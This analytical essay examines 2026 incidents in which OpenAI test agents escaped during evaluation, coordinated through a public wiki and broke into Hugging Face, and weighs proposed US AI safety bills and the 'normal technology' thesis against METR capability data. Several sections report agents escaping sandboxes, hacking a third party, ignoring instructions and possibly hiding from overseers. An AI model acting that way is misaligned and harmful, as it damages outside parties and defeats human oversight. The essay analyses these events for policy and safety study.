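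Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of FRONTIER in July, with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. That version would have overridden new state laws on auditing and incident reporting, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explains. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July version of the bill required developers to report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If that had been law, if the wiki had counted as such an incident, and if OpenAI knew about it by June 26, its silence until September 4 could have led to penalties of up to about $70 million. That might have changed the company's decision, even though no victim was likely to sue.

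Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on December 3. In September, he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The bill relies on outside verification organizations and includes a licensing system for releases. Licensing would not have covered the July attack well, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model. Licensing also resembles the restrictions on access to AI that Kapoor and Narayanan opposed in 2025.

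SAFE AI comes closest to what they ask for. It is the only one with a liability regime, which covers unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. The bill would also let CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which applies to how a company works as much as to its models.

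In other respects, SAFE AI goes beyond Kapoor and Narayanan's two proposals. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Supporters of Amodei's or Altman's proposals might like these powers best.

Even SAFE AI might not have prevented the July attack. The agents escaped during a test of what they could do, so requiring tests before models are used would not have been enough. The government's evaluators would also have had to inspect the test environment, and know enough about computer security to notice the problem with Artifactory. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly warns that the check before release in OpenAI's blueprint would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. But it adds that, with only about five leading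 companies to cover, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

The three sponsors of SAFE AI stress that it sets a minimum for the states. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling." One of the sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, so it is the only one of the current bills with formal support from both parties. But it is still a discussion draft, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must start again.

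Delay may be the greater weakness. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of SAFE AI's other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, it would grow about 32-fold in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard.

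The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given leading AI developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Companies may therefore have auditors well before Congress decides what the auditors should check or who pays when they miss something.

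## Whether the incidents fit the idea of normal technology

Since 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that society will have time to respond to the dangers of AI. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for that argument because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI was still testing and never meant to release. Kapoor and Narayanan admit three mistakes but think most of their framework has held up.

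### Three admitted mistakes

Kapoor and Narayanan write that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability across domains, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in an area such as cybersecurity.

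The mistake about development is the most fundamental. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that because risks come mainly from deployment, the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. When they restated their thesis that September, they made this point central and concluded that people need not worry as much about how fast capabilities develop. A product may spread slowly enough for society to intervene, but an agent can escape during testing if it finds a way out. Narayanan and Kapoor could defend their claim by counting a company's internal use of a model as deployment, but deployment would then begin during testing, and society would lose most of the delay that gives it time to intervene.

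"AI as Normal Technology" based its trust in companies partly on the history of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper concluded that safety had helped decide which companies succeeded. But car crashes happen in public, and a regulator could take away a car company's license. Customers could not see OpenAI's test environment, and the damage fell on another company.

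The 2025 essay had a better explanation for such cases. It described how meatpackers and steamboat companies neglected safety when the harm fell on other people, until regulation made the companies responsible for it. It treated competition that erodes safety as less of a worry in developing AI methods than in using AI products. Yet a developer that badly wants to be first may tolerate a careless test if fixing it would cause a delay.

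The 2025 essay had also discussed jaggedness, contrasting AI's fast progress in chess with its slow progress in driving. Hacking is closer to chess, because a model can practice safely on copies of real servers. The essay also argued that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles real professional work. That is often true of law, but it is less true of hacking, because breaking into a practice server is much like breaking into a real one.

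In April 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR. They discussed whether AI ability would become more even. Narayanan thought the newest models seemed to be making it less even, since they were good at tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. But he used this unevenness mainly to explain why jobs would change gradually, with people moving to whatever AI could not yet do. He also thought cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place". He did not point out that uneven progress also means a dangerous skill can arrive years before the general ability that people are watching for.

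He told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on that being difficult. On this point he was more cautious than OpenAI turned out to be.

### The continuity hypothesis

The conversation is also the source of the authors' "continuity hypothesis," the claim that dangerous AI behavior becomes visible while its harms are still small, leaving time to respond. Cotra asked Narayanan why he expected so much warning, and he gave three reasons.

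He expected progress to be gradual by default, and thought people could make it more so by measuring AI carefully and by letting weak systems spread, so that society built up an "immune system" before strong ones arrived. He also thought that without continuity, policy would be very hard to make well, because the case for costly precautions would have the same structure as an argument that aliens might land tomorrow. This last reason may be a good one about which arguments should persuade governments, but it does not make a warning more likely.

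Cotra feared that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so outsiders would notice few effects until they arrived all at once. Narayanan acknowledged that he was assuming there would be an early warning. He said that if none came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement.

In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan count the summer's incidents as evidence for the hypothesis. The agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm", and they were bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the harms were relatively small, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

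The sequence of events inside OpenAI supports the normal-technology view. The behavior got worse in stages, from a stray file in the package store in April to the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Most of the stages left records, and someone who had seen the whole sequence would have had almost twelve weeks to stop it.

The claim about hiding is weaker. The wiki agents were easy to trace. Many used names that referred to OpenAI, and about 98.5% of their edits to the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). But the July agents rarely tried to hide from people, so their record is little evidence of how well they could have hidden.

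The evidence also has a selection problem, because it includes only the cases that somebody caught. Any agents that hid successfully would be missing from it, and the agents that were caught would look just as incompetent either way. The incidents show that some dangerous behavior appears early and in a mild form, but they cannot show that all of it does.

### A delay of one doubling

A warning is useful only if it comes before the danger has grown much. According to the timeline in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, OpenAI's agents first tried to edit a public wiki on May 11. The public learned of the wiki activity on September 4, 116 days later.

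METR's measurements of AI time horizons give a rough idea of how much AI changes over such a period. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much sooner, and it may still fail at some short tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues, whose estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time came out in November, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon keeps doubling at that rate, its growth during a delay is:

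growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The wiki delay was about 3.8 months, so the horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^(3.8 ÷ 3.6), or roughly 2.1. The table shows the same calculation for other delays.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First wiki attempt to public report | 116 days | 2.1 times |
| First OpenAI-linked visit to the wiki to public report | 75 days | 1.6 times |
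| Break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's announcement | 10 days | 1.07 times |
| Anthropic's January incident to its discovery by the company | About 7 months | 3.8 times |

By the time anyone outside OpenAI could discuss the wiki agents, leading models could probably handle tasks about twice as long. If lawmakers or other companies took another four months to respond, leading models would by then handle tasks about four times as long as they originally could. The attack on Hugging Face fits the hypothesis much better, because OpenAI announced it within days, though only after Hugging Face had noticed the intruder and disclosed the break-in.

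Doubling an AI system's time horizon does not mean doubling its danger, and some doublings take more improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The horizons of today's best models are already well past 30 minutes.

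The calculation also depends only on the doubling time, which is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in the doubling time would put growth during the wiki delay between about 1.9 and 2.3 times. METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, and the possible bias from this remains untested.

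The uncertainty about particular models matters more for early warning. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. With estimates this imprecise for the most capable models, evaluators could easily miss when a model becomes dangerous.

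In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real one and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap is growing. This is good evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy. It is less reassuring about rogue agents, because hacking gives quick, clear results and so resembles METR's tasks more than it resembles ordinary office work.

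The delay was also partly a failure of communication. A team at OpenAI had seen the internal message board in May, but the signs did not reach people who would act on them. Narayanan's second reason allows for this, because he thought continuity depended partly on people's choices. He told Cotra that he strongly supported making companies reveal more about how they use AI internally. The hypothesis is therefore safer as a goal for policy than as a fact that policy can rely on, because early signs give society time only if someone has to report them.

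### Faster progress inside Anthropic

Cotra feared in 2025 that the important changes would happen inside AI companies. In November METR published evidence from one of them, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, using about 15 interviews and data on unreleased models, computing power and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

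Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it is very unsure of that share. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

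Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He also argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, which matters for early warning. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws the same lesson. Even Ryan Greenblatt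 of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

None of this refutes the 2025 essay, which expected AI to play a gradually larger role in AI research and doubted there would be a single decisive moment of self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. But faster research makes slow disclosure a bigger problem. If progress is twice as fast, as much can change during a four-month delay as used to change in eight months. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but this view became public only in November.

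### What AI still does badly

Kapoor and Narayanan answered much of this in November, when they and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously, but they still think human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, new medicines must still go through clinical trials that take years. The lab aims to find out which of those delays people can safely shorten.

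This argument is convincing for medicine, because a treatment helps nobody until doctors use it, but it applies less well to harm. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face without Hugging Face having to adopt them first. Cotra had already told Narayanan in 2025 that harmful uses, unlike helpful ones, would not be delayed by the need for regulation and public acceptance.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended tasks. They base this partly on an experiment from the summer, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished research papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, computing power for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors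 then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the human authors without seeing their answer.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers failed clearly, with overall scores of two and one out of six. They proposed research directions similar to the human authors' but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They left more than half of their model credits unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

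Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges that some members are known for a position in this debate. It recruited collaborators with other views, and they still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or simply got stuck. Developers have since released stronger models, and the team plans to repeat the test with some of them.

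METR's newer tests are consistent with the earlier result and make it more credible. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

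AI can progress quickly on checkable tasks and still do poorly on open-ended ones. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. As an invented example, suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on engineering. If AI makes the engineering 100 times faster, the project still takes 50.5 days, which is almost twice as fast. Making the engineering instantaneous would save only another half a day.

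METR's estimate for Anthropic is also about two. The match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but it shows how a company could double its pace and then stall until AI learned to do the other half of the work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against a stall. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

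Agents' poor research judgment mainly eases worries about self-improvement. The July agents did not need to invent a good research question, because they had a score to reach and could tell at once whether a password worked. The agents in the experiment also ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time and how long the papers could be, which made them worse researchers but gives little reason to expect agents to stay within their limits.

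The experiment belongs to a larger project, CRUX, which tests agents on long, realistic tasks. In its first test, an agent had to develop and publish a mobile app almost on its own, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* lists early warning among the project's aims. Narayanan told Cotra that continuity would need this kind of measurement. But the project covers abilities that researchers can test from outside, and the summer's warnings were in OpenAI's own records.

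### Is "normal" still saying anything?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, claims that the thesis now survives only as a truism or by stretching the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor left themselves open to this criticism in 2025, when they granted that their thesis looked "almost tautological" to many readers and said that anyone who shared their account of how technology affects society already accepted it. If the thesis is only that inventions need people and institutions before they change the world, the summer's incidents with rogue agents cannot be evidence against it.

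Other critics object to the comparison with electricity. They argue that a change can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it, and that slow adoption is better evidence about institutions than about the technology. No earlier general-purpose technology made plans or looked for ways around restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that "normal" was always partly advice about how to treat AI. That advice has held up fairly well, since logging, restricted access and outside inspection all look sensible after July, but the prediction that nothing much would go wrong before deployment has not held up.

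Audrey Watters, who writes critically about technology in education, rejects the word "normal" for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks people who fear superintelligence vastly exaggerate what AI can do, but she argues that calling AI normal makes it part of a story of inevitable progress and discourages people from refusing it. She thinks the important question is who has the power to make decisions about technology, and she draws on the historian David Noble, who described how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in postwar America while engineers presented it as neutral.

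Watters is partly unfair to accuse Kapoor and Narayanan of treating AI as inevitable, because they explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But they accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and the STABL announcement criticizes people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly ask how a company could safely run tens of thousands of hacking agents, while Watters would presumably ask why it should run them at all.

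### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan told Cotra in 2025 that the most convincing evidence against his speed limit would be a real-world ability that AI had developed entirely or mostly in a lab. The July agents nearly fit that description, since they had apparently learned to hack largely in training and then broke into a real company. He could answer that hacking is unusually easy to simulate. The same result in a field where feedback is slow and mistakes are harmful, such as driving or legal work, would be much harder to reconcile with the speed limit.

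He also said that his views would change substantially if AI companies were rapidly giving AI systems broad authority to lead teams, handle purchases and move large sums of money. Outsiders would need regular access to the companies to see whether this was happening. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a start, but most of what it found informative is not public.

Repeating the shadow evaluations is the obvious way to test the claim about open-ended research. If new models began to produce papers that the original authors would accept, across many subjects, the normal-technology view would lose its main evidence that judgment is holding back self-improvement. A further acceleration at Anthropic would then be more alarming than the present one.

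The continuity hypothesis would fail most clearly if the first known case of some new behavior were already a disaster. It would also be in doubt if investigators discovered that agents had deliberately hidden for months from a company that was looking for them. Less dramatic evidence against it could come sooner. If agents at a major company escape again next summer through an unmonitored shared login, that would show that a timely warning had failed to prevent a repeat.
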